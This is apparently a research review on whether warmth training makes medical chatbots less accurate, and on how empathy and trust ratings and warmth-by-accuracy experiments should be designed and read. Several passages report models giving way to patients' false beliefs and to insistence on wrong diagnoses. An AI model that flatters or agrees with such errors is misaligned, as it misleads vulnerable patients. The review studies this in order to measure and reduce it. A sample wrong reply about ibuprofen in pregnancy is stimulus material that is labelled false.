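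The test questions should be worded the way patients write and should not offer answer choices. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that errors rose from 36.5% to 46.2% across 12 models when the same medical facts were written in a patient's voice instead of a clinical one. In *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the multiple-choice options reduced accuracy on MedQA by 22.2%. A model that passes a multiple-choice exam may therefore do much worse with real patient messages, before or after training for warmth.

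Clinicians should mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A warm style would reveal the version and might also make the marker more lenient, so software could first reduce each answer to a plain list of its medical claims. An AI judge can do most of the marking if it agrees closely with clinicians on a sample.

Suppose the check gives these error rates:

| Form of question | Original model | Trained on ordinary wording | Trained on warm wording |
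|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| Distress | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| False belief | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Both | 21% | 26% | 38% |

In this invented case, training added 5 points of error on plain questions, only 1 of which came from warmth. When the patient was both distressed and mistaken, training added 17 points, 12 of which came from warmth. Shi and colleagues would therefore be right about plain questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues would be right about vulnerable patients. The developer would need better training data to fix the loss of accuracy on plain questions, and a different way of teaching warmth to fix the loss with vulnerable patients.

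The more questions the check uses, the smaller the loss of accuracy it can detect. Every version answers the same questions, so the difference in errors between two versions depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the trained model gets wrong and c the number that only the original gets wrong, the rise in errors across n questions is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With 500 questions, b = 60 and c = 25, the rise is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 10.6. If the versions disagreed at the same rate, the developer would need about 3,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2 percentage points.

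The average also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Approving ibuprofen at thirty weeks of pregnancy is much worse than giving the wrong name for a harmless rash. Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which errors are unacceptable however rare they are, and how large an increase in the others would rule out the warm model.

### Remedies

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed two remedies but tested neither. One is to reward warmth and accuracy together during training. Shi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mainly to be more empathetic, but part of the reward came from an AI judge that rated each reply for accuracy and other qualities.

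The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its medical scores barely changed, but its general knowledge score fell from 35% to 29%. The accuracy reward was weak because the judge had no reference answers, so it could have rewarded a convincing mistake. A stronger reward would use questions with known answers and give no credit for kindness when the medical content is wrong. The result also comes from a single training run on one small model.

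The other proposal is to train on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. For the woman who thinks ibuprofen is safe, the reply might be, "I can see why you'd hope so after a night like that, but please don't take it this late in pregnancy." Cheung and Yang tried something similar, rewriting users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and pairing them with warm replies that calmed the situation without giving way. All four models became warmer and complied less often with harmful requests. But their scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, and the researchers did not test medical accuracy or responses to false beliefs.

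Developers need to select such examples carefully. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to show more willingness to listen, and a common set of measures for social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. A filter based on those measures would remove the examples that teach a model to disagree kindly. The filter should instead check whether the reply corrects the false claim, regardless of how sympathetic it sounds.

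Medical training may also help. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, insistence on a plausible wrong diagnosis lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on MedQA cases by 31.9 points. It lowered the accuracy of MedGemma-27B, which shares the same base model but has further medical training, by 17.1 points. This is encouraging for developers who already train on medical material, although the drop is still large and neither model had warmth training.

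No training remedy has yet passed a test that combines medical questions, distress and false beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that nobody has established a training fix for sycophancy in general, and they cite work in which models trained on carefully filtered data still became sycophantic. For now, a developer with a capable model should first try a prompt that asks for brief empathy and firm correction, and run the same check on the prompted model. If it still agrees with worried patients' false beliefs, the developer can have it edit a clinician's reply instead of giving medical advice itself.

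## What ratings of empathy and trust do and do not show

A before-and-after check can show how often a warm model gives wrong advice, but not whether patients notice. Most evidence on what patients notice comes from studies in which people rate replies to medical questions for empathy or trust. These ratings are easy to misread because they can depend on a reply's length, its stated author and who is rating it.

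### ChatGPT against doctors on a public forum

The best-known of these studies, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers. In December 2022 they put the questions to ChatGPT, which was a few weeks old and ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals then compared the doctor's reply to each question with ChatGPT's, without being told who had written them. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations.

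One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied in three sentences that it sounded as if the person would be fine, that they should flush the eye, and that they could call poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, described when to seek urgent care and added that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave ChatGPT 4.67 out of 5 for empathy and the doctor 2.33. But most of ChatGPT's extra words were instructions, so the raters may partly have been rewarding thoroughness.

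The raters were also five of the study's coauthors, and none was the patient. A later German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster and colleagues, 2024), partly filled this gap, using 100 real questions from an online platform. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, reports that 64 patients who did not know the source of the replies gave GPT-4's 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' 2.70. So patients can share the professionals' preference, at least when they read replies to other people's questions.

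The lack of a separate accuracy score is a bigger gap, though Ayers and colleagues' raters could consider accuracy when they scored quality. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of drug questions sent in by health professionals, evaluators found that the share of replies with factual errors was three to eight times as high for ChatGPT as for physicians. Those questions were harder than most on AskDocs, so the result does not give an error rate for the replies in Ayers and colleagues' study. It does show that a chatbot can be much less accurate than physicians.

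Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* points out that the raters may also have recognized ChatGPT's replies by their style and much greater length. The doctors were busy volunteers with no access to the patient's record, so their replies are a poor guide to how doctors write to their own patients.

Most later studies also favour the chatbot, though usually by less. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies and found that ratings of empathy were on average 0.87 standard deviations higher for ChatGPT than for humans. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. The gap in Ayers and colleagues' study was 1.91 standard deviations, the second largest of the 13. Only one of the pooled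 studies used a validated empathy questionnaire, and its gap was 0.15, the smallest of those that favoured the chatbot. In two dermatology studies, the human clinicians received higher ratings.

Empathy ratings also depend on the model. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies from two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with doctors' replies on Reddit. Both models did better than the doctors on empathy, but assessors were significantly more likely to disagree that a reply was empathetic when it came from GPT-5 than when it came from Gemini.

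### Who people think wrote the reply

Ayers and colleagues hid the source of each reply, but a real chatbot should identify itself. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how naming the source affects ratings, using 65 of the same questions. They analysed ratings from 1,454 people in the United States, each of whom read one question and one reply and imagined being the patient. The researchers varied both the reply's actual source and the source they gave the reader. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

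| Real author | Rating | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | Trust | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| ChatGPT | Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | Empathy | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Replacing a physician's reply with ChatGPT's raised trust by 0.82 points, regardless of who was named as the author. Naming a physician as the author raised trust by 0.36 points, whoever wrote the reply. So a label can change trust by nearly half as much as a different reply does. A study that hides the source or names a doctor will probably overstate how much people would trust a chatbot that identifies itself as AI.

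The effect of the stated author is less certain than the effect of the reply itself. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who could not correctly recall the stated author or who failed other checks. This left 978 people who were told a physician wrote the reply and 476 who were told a chatbot did. If people in the chatbot group failed the checks more often, those who remained may have differed from the physician group in other ways.

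Eleven research assistants, who did not know the source, also coded the wording of the replies. ChatGPT's contained more validation and reassurance, but the largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians' averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 and ChatGPT's averaging 1.11. ChatGPT's replies also contained more biomedical information and clearer steps. Any of these differences could have raised trust, so the 0.82 points cannot be credited to expressed empathy alone. Ruben and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct.

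### Longer replies and higher scores

A short reply may seem hurried just because it is short. In Ayers and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. Raters preferred ChatGPT's replies 78.6% of the time overall, but 62.0% of the time when the comparison included only the longest quarter of the doctors' replies. Even that quarter started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. A gap in length remained, so the comparison cannot show which reply people would prefer at equal length.

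*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) found a similar pattern on a small scale. Thirty people rated replies to nine situations, such as telling a patient that the laboratory had lost a blood sample. Replies from ChatGPT and Claude averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 2.6 for those from health professionals. The length of the replies accounted for about 48% of the variation in their average scores.

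That figure does not mean that length caused half of the advantage. The analysis pooled replies from people and chatbots, and the chatbots tended to write more. If raters preferred the chatbots' replies for some other reason, length would still have predicted the scores. Comparing long and short replies by the same writer would better show the effect of length.

Longer replies also have room for more comfort and practical help. The highest-scoring reply, written for a patient stuck in an emergency department, acknowledged the frustration, apologised, explained the delay and offered a blanket, water, snacks and regular updates. Cutting it to four sentences would have removed some of that help. Researchers who match replies for length therefore have to decide how much comfort and how much instruction to keep.

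One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review did test short replies. Medical students rated the empathy of answers to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full-length answers scored higher than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers' scores did not differ significantly from the clinicians' (p = 0.125). The estimates were imprecise, so brief answers may still have had an advantage that the study was too small to detect.

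### Trust in accurate and inaccurate answers

None of these ratings can show whether readers trust correct answers more than incorrect ones, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected this information in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study led from the MIT Media Lab. The journal NEJM AI published a version in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

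The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy. The researchers then chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers.

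They recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments, and nearly all passed the screening. Everyone read ten questions, each with an answer drawn at random from the three groups of answers. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

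In the second experiment, a new group rated the answers without being told the source. They imagined that they were the patient and had asked their doctor the question.

| Average rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
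| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |

People trusted accurate AI answers only 0.20 points more than inaccurate ones, and they judged 87% of the inaccurate answers valid. They also said they were almost as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice, though nobody in the study had to act on it.

"Inaccurate" covers a wide range of answers. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" scored 9 points, so it counted as low accuracy even though none of them had called it wrong. Trusting a doubtful answer is a smaller mistake than trusting a dangerous one. GPT-3 also gave only one answer per question, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were to different questions, which may explain some of the small difference in trust.

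The physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them, and this may have made them harsher. Shekar and colleagues had three of these physicians rate the doctors' answers too, while six other physicians rated both kinds without knowing the source. The three who knew the source rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate, strong and complete than the doctors', while the other six rated the two about equally, with no significant difference on any measure. Some of this gap may reflect different personal standards, because the two groups were made up of different physicians. But if knowing the source did affect their judgement, some of the answers that they judged inaccurate and people trusted may have been reasonable.

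### What the MIT study cannot settle

Shekar and colleagues describe people's reactions to inaccurate AI answers and to doctors' answers as similar because the differences in trust and willingness to follow advice were not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the reactions were equal. Accurate AI answers scored 0.41 points higher on trust than doctors' answers (p = 0.005), which implies a standard error of roughly 0.15. If the other comparisons were about as precise, the 0.21-point lead of inaccurate AI answers over doctors' answers has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.5, so people may have trusted the inaccurate answers as much as half a point more, or slightly less.

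The 0.20-point difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate AI answers also has an interval from about −0.1 to 0.5. The study is therefore compatible with readers detecting none of the errors or a fair number of them.

It also does not show that warmth caused the trust. The three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length (40 to 47 words on average), in how positive their wording was, or in a standard readability score. Nobody rated how warm or empathetic the answers were. With only 30 answers per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in tone, but the published examples do not suggest one. For instance, neither the doctor nor GPT-3 offered any comfort when someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain the air around a collapsed lung. GPT-3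 said in one sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

Clarity is a more likely explanation. People reported understanding both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers, although the readability scores did not differ significantly. Those scores are based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so they miss other things that make an answer hard to follow. One HealthTap doctor's advice on taping fingers, for example, is full of typing errors and unfinished thoughts. GPT-3 wrote clean sentences whether or not they were true. Readers may have taken fluent writing as a sign of competence, which would fit the idea that patients can judge accuracy only by what they can see.

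In the third experiment, researchers told each person that all the answers they read came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, regardless of the real source. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but people trusted accurate AI answers significantly more when they were labeled as a doctor's than when they were labeled as coming from an AI or an AI-assisted doctor.

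For inaccurate AI answers, the label had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.49). This does not establish that a doctor's name raises trust only in accurate advice. Only about 33 people saw each label, and the same underlying effect can easily be significant in one group of answers and not in another. Ruben and colleagues found, in a much larger sample, that a physician's name raised trust by the same amount for both kinds of reply, but they did not separate correct advice from incorrect.

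GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models make fewer of its mistakes, so patients get wrong answers less often. But this doesn't help patients recognise the wrong answers they still get, and a rare error may be harder to catch in a fluent, usually reliable source.

### When patients trusted the doctors more

Ratings do not always favour AI. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, used 4,257 records of written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. They had GPT-4 reply to the same patients. Twenty people in treatment for cancer and a panel of three oncologists rated the replies without being told the source.

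In consultations about education, such as explaining a scan, the patients found about 78% of both the doctors' and GPT-4's replies at least moderately trustworthy. When the consultation involved a medical decision, such as choosing a treatment, the figure was 93% for the doctors and only 51% for GPT-4.

The two panels disagreed sharply about empathy. The table shows the percentage of replies that each panel put in the top two of five categories, calculated from the published counts.

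| Consultation | Panel | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Education | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Medical decision | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Medical decision | Patients | 70% | 17% |

If Bai and colleagues had asked only the oncologists, they would have concluded that GPT-4's replies were the more empathetic ones in both settings. They suggest that the length of these replies gave the oncologists a false sense of empathy and made it hard for patients to find the main point. Longer replies can therefore lower ratings as well as raise them.

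Accuracy explains little of the patients' distrust. The oncologists judged 98.0% of the doctors' replies about medical decisions fully accurate and 96.9% of GPT-4's, a gap of about 1 percentage point, while the gap in trust was 43 points. The patients also found GPT-4's replies about decisions less complete and much less empathetic, and either difference could have lowered their trust.

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in these consultations. Many of the patients already knew their oncologist, so they left out their medical history, and GPT-4 could not ask for it. A patient who reported nausea might get general dietary advice from GPT-4, while the doctor would consider whether chemotherapy was the cause. Advice that ignores a patient's treatment may seem uncaring and untrustworthy, even if none of it is false.

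The patient panel also had weaknesses. Its members were volunteers from the 76 people invited, and they rated other people's consultations. Each assessed about 425 records, with two sets of replies per record, so some may have lost patience with the longer ones. But unlike most online raters, they knew what it is like to message an oncologist about cancer.

### Questions to ask of a rating

How well a study supports the claim that patients find a chatbot kinder or more trustworthy than a doctor depends on who rated the replies, whether the raters were ill themselves, and whether they knew the source. It also depends on whether the replies were of similar length and whether any of the advice was wrong. The table gives these details for the main studies.

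| Study | Who rated? | Were they ill? | Did they know the source? | Similar length? | Were errors identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Five health professionals | No, they rated as professionals | Hidden, but they could have guessed | No | No |
| Ruben and colleagues | 1,454 people online | They imagined being the patient | Told, sometimes falsely | No | No |
| *Empathy AI in healthcare* | 30 people online | Not selected for illness | Hidden, but they often guessed | No | No |
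| Shekar and colleagues | 300 people online | They imagined being the patient | Hidden or randomly labelled | Yes, on average | Yes, by physicians who knew the source |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 patients and three oncologists | The patients had cancer, but rated other people's consultations | Hidden | Not controlled | Yes, by oncologists |

Whether higher trust benefits patients depends on the answer to the question about errors. The same rise in trust could help patients follow sound advice or lead the pregnant woman to take the ibuprofen, and an average trust score cannot distinguish these cases.

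## How to test the effect of warmth apart from that of accuracy

Researchers can separate the two effects by varying warmth and accuracy independently in a two-by-two design. They prepare a correct and an incorrect answer to each medical question, write each one in both a warm and a neutral style, and compare how people respond to the four versions. Each style appears equally often with correct and incorrect answers, so researchers won't mistake one effect for the other.

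Leaving out some combinations of the features being tested makes the results much harder to interpret. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot exchanges, ten accurate and five inaccurate, which also varied in how confident they sounded and whether they carried a disclaimer. The exchanges did not cover every combination for every health problem, so a difference between confident and tentative replies could come from the topics or the advice rather than from the confidence. Denecke and Gabarron call their analysis exploratory for this reason.

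### Writing the four replies

The simplest method is to write the opening and the advice separately. For the pregnant woman with back pain, the parts could be:

| Part | Version | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Warm | I'm so sorry about your back, and that you've hardly slept. That sounds really hard. |
| Opening | Neutral | This reply concerns the use of ibuprofen for back pain at thirty weeks of pregnancy. |
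| Advice | Correct | Do not take ibuprofen. This late in pregnancy it can harm the baby's circulation. Paracetamol is the usual choice. |
| Advice | Wrong | You can take ibuprofen. This late in pregnancy it cannot harm the baby's circulation. Ibuprofen is the usual choice. |

Either opening can go with either piece of advice. All four replies are 34 words long, so length cannot explain a preference for the warm ones. None contains "probably" or "I think", because a reply that sounds surer may also seem more competent. The warm opening avoids "it makes sense to be worried" because a reader might take it as a warning about ibuprofen.

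These openings vary only expressed empathy. A test of warmth more broadly would add other cues, such as an informal register, but then nobody could tell which cue had the effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a two-by-two design with general-knowledge questions. The chatbot rewrote neutral answers in a warm style, which kept the content similar. But every warm answer also gained the opening "Amazing question!", some emojis and a closing offer to explore the topic further. The experiment can therefore measure only the combined effect of these changes, not the effect of friendly wording alone.

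Researchers need several dozen medical questions, each with its own correct and wrong answer. If they use only one, such as one about ibuprofen in pregnancy, many readers may happen to know the answer. Yazan and colleagues used six questions, and participants' accuracy varied more between questions than between people. Recruiting more people does not make up for having too few questions.

### Checking the replies and running the experiment

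Clinicians who did not write the replies should check that the advice labelled correct is correct, grade how dangerous the wrong advice is, and compare the warm and neutral versions claim by claim. Software like the two-way fact check that Luo and colleagues used can do a first pass, but it can miss vague reassurance, so the clinicians should look especially for that. Denecke and Gabarron labelled their own replies as accurate or inaccurate without asking a clinician, so some of their labels may be wrong.

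A separate group of readers then rates how friendly each reply sounds. If they hardly notice the difference in style, the experiment cannot show much about warmth. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, a difference of about 0.77 standard deviations. Even the neutral chatbot scored above the midpoint of 4, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

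The same readers should rate how clear and how knowledgeable the replies sound. If the warm versions sound clearer, the researchers should rewrite them. If they sound more knowledgeable, the wording may be flawed, or people may credit a friendly speaker with more expertise. The second would be part of warmth's effect, so the researchers should not remove it.

In the main experiment, software randomly assigns versions of the replies and shuffles the order of the questions. No participant should see two versions of the reply to the same question, because the contradiction would reveal the design. Everyone should receive the same information about who wrote the replies, since a physician's name can raise trust by itself. Participants first state what they would do without advice. They then read the reply, decide again and rate their trust in it.

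Afterwards, the researchers must correct every error. Some participants may be pregnant, or may become pregnant later, and remember the false claim that ibuprofen is safe during pregnancy. Each participant should see every wrong claim they read next to the right advice, and answer a short question to confirm that they understood. People who leave early need the correction too, so the researchers should have a way to contact them. It is also sensible to exclude anyone who currently has the condition in question.

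### One set of ratings, two answers

Suppose participants rate their trust from 1 to 5, with these invented averages:

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Neutral | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Gain from warmth | 0.2 | 0.6 | |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other. Correct replies average 4.2 in trust and wrong ones 3.6, so accuracy raises trust by 0.6. Warm replies average 4.1 and neutral ones 3.7, so warmth raises trust by 0.4, which is less than accuracy does.

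An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here, warmth adds 0.6 to trust in wrong advice but only 0.2 to trust in correct advice, which halves the gap in trust between them from 0.8 to 0.4. These ratings suggest that warmth makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who reported only the main effects would conclude that accuracy matters more than warmth and miss this safety problem.

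The sizes of these effects depend on the replies as well as on the readers. Accuracy would have seemed to matter a great deal if the wrong reply had recommended drinking bleach for back pain, which almost everyone would have rejected, and very little if it had given a slightly wrong cut-off week for ibuprofen. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 11% of participants agreed that wrong advice about heartburn was accurate, compared with 36% for wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. The effect of warmth also depends on how much of it a reply contains, which can range from one kind sentence to a page of endearments.

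A finding that accuracy matters more than warmth applies only to the particular errors and style tested. It is most useful when current chatbots make those errors and a company might use that style. Testing mild, moderate and dangerous errors, with at least two levels of warmth, would show how much the result depends on those choices.

The top of the scale could also create an interaction in the ratings that does not exist in people's trust. When people's trust is already high, they have little room to report more. Raising a rating from 4.1 to 4.3 might take as much extra trust as raising one from 3.3 to 3.9. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a statistics tutorial, gives the rule that researchers should not interpret such an interaction if it is smaller than both main effects.

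Applying the rule here requires putting the interaction on the same scale as the main effects. The main effect of accuracy is half the sum of the two gaps, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, so the comparable interaction is half their difference, (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2. This is smaller than both main effects, 0.6 and 0.4, so the invented ratings do not establish that warmth impairs judgement. They would be more convincing if the warm replies had received the same rating whether right or wrong.

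Ratings near the top of the scale are common. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues had 191 caregivers rate GPT-4o's answers about children's infections on eight qualities. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for each quality.

### How many participants the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. Suppose each participant gives one rating and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ. To detect a main effect of size δ, the total number of participants is about

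N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.4, N is 196, or 49 people for each version of the reply.

Detecting the 0.4 interaction, the difference between the two gaps, takes about 784 people, four times as many as a main effect of the same size. A main effect compares the averages of two halves of the participants. The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, and the random errors in all four add up, making its variance four times as large.

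A study with only 196 people would detect this interaction about 29% of the time. Only an estimate of at least 0.56 would be statistically significant, so the study could detect the interaction only by overestimating it. If a small study finds no significant interaction, warmth may still impair judgement, and any significant estimate from such a study is probably too large.

Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, explain how quickly the required sample size grows. Finding that people trust correct neutral replies more than wrong ones, with a gap of 0.8, takes about 49 people. Testing whether warmth removes that gap completely takes four times that number (196), and testing whether warmth halves it takes 16 times that number (784). Schweizer and Köppel also cite an analysis of replication projects in which 8 of 41 interactions held up when other researchers repeated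 the study, compared with 48 of 90 other effects.

A common shortcut makes such failures more likely. *Looking inside the black box*, which describes a trial of printed messages to doctors, calculates the group size for an ordinary two-group study and uses it for each of the four groups. For an effect of half a standard deviation, this method gives 63 people per group, or 252 in all. That is more than enough to detect main effects of that size, but a trial this large would detect an equally large interaction only about half the time.

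The study needs fewer participants if each person rates several replies. If everyone rates one reply of each kind, on four different questions, the interaction becomes a single score per person, which is the neutral gap minus the warm gap. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* shows that researchers can plan the study around that score. If any two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.5, about 98 people are enough.

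But people who see both styles may guess what the study is about. Yazan and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant either the warm or the neutral chatbot, which gave three correct and three wrong answers. This design needs about 196 people to detect the 0.4 interaction if each person sees one correct and one wrong reply and the correlation is the same.

All these figures leave out differences between questions, so they are minimums. A more realistic method is to simulate the experiment many times, with questions and people that vary as they did in a pilot study, and count how often the analysis finds the effect. Huang and colleagues chose their sample size from 1,000 simulated datasets, though they simulated only differences between people.

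### Measuring whether people follow the advice

Trust ratings leave open what people would do, so the experiment should also record whether they follow each reply. Suppose the results are:

| Style | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Warm | 88% | 55% | 1.05 | −0.65 |

The gap between the share of people who follow correct advice and the share who follow incorrect advice shrinks from 40 percentage points to 33. This suggests that warmth makes people worse at telling the two apart, but the gap could also shrink because the share who follow correct advice cannot exceed 100%. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how readily they agree in general.

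Signal detection theory assumes that every reply seems convincing to some degree, and that a person follows it if it passes their personal threshold. Correct replies vary in how convincing they seem along one bell curve, and wrong replies along another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It is zero for someone who cannot tell correct replies from wrong ones.

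Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the theory to AI advice with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that people follow, and F is the share of wrong advice they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the neutral replies, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′, which is z(H) − z(F), is 1.095. For the warm replies, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.55) is 0.126, so d′ is 1.049.

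The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves. Zero means no leaning either way, a negative value means that people tend to accept advice, and a positive value means that they tend to reject it. In this example, warmth moves c from −0.29 to −0.65 and barely changes d′, so people become more willing to follow any advice but can tell correct from wrong advice almost as well as before. If d′ had not changed, people who followed 88% of the correct advice would have followed 53% of the wrong advice. Poorer discrimination therefore accounts for only 2 of the 15 percentage points by which following wrong advice increased.

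Greater readiness to follow a chatbot's answers can still do harm, depending on how often the chatbot is right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, warmth leads people to follow 72 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. Patients then benefit overall only if the harm from following a wrong answer is less than 4.8 times the benefit from following a correct one. If only 500 are correct, warmth leads people to follow 40 more correct answers and 75 more wrong ones. A developer might therefore reasonably want the warm version of a very accurate chatbot, but the plain version would be safer for a less accurate one.

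If a participant follows all five correct replies, H is 100%, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which may be wrong. Researchers can check this by asking participants how sure they are of each decision, which shows what would happen at stricter and looser thresholds.

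People may also appear to follow advice when they had already made the same decision. A woman who already planned to avoid ibuprofen has not relied on the chatbot when it tells her to avoid it. Participants should therefore state a decision before they see the reply. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, 20 of which recorded a first decision in this way.

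Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes, people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. Patients with no initial opinion may be much easier to persuade. Stating a decision first might also make people more stubborn, so one group should see the AI's reply without deciding first.

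### What each instrument misses

No single instrument can measure warmth, accuracy, trust and reliance together.

| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction scales | What people think of a reply | They do not show what people would do |
| Patients' ratings of clinician empathy | Whole consultations | They also cover explanation and shared decisions |
| Clinicians' accuracy ratings | Whether the advice is right, and how dangerous an error is | They do not show how patients react |
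| AI judges | Sorting many replies by clearly visible features | Style can sway them |
| Behaviour, such as checking or seeking care | Reliance | Personal habits and access to care affect it |

Researchers should report separate scores for trust and distrust, because a kind reply might make a patient more trusting without removing a specific suspicion about the advice. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most, which has seven items about trust and five about distrust. The 1,485 participants watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single combined score fitted their answers poorly, while separate scores fitted acceptably.

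Asking people directly whether warmth influences them is unreliable. Before reading any answers, the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study rated accuracy and credibility as the most important qualities and empathy as the least. But their later ratings of the answers' usefulness and thoroughness predicted satisfaction better than their ratings of accuracy did, and empathy was also a significant predictor. The accuracy ratings measured only how correct the answers seemed to the caregivers. Participants also disagreed more about empathy than about any other quality, and 18 rejected any display of it by an AI. An average effect of warmth near zero could therefore hide one group that trusts warm replies more and another that trusts them less.

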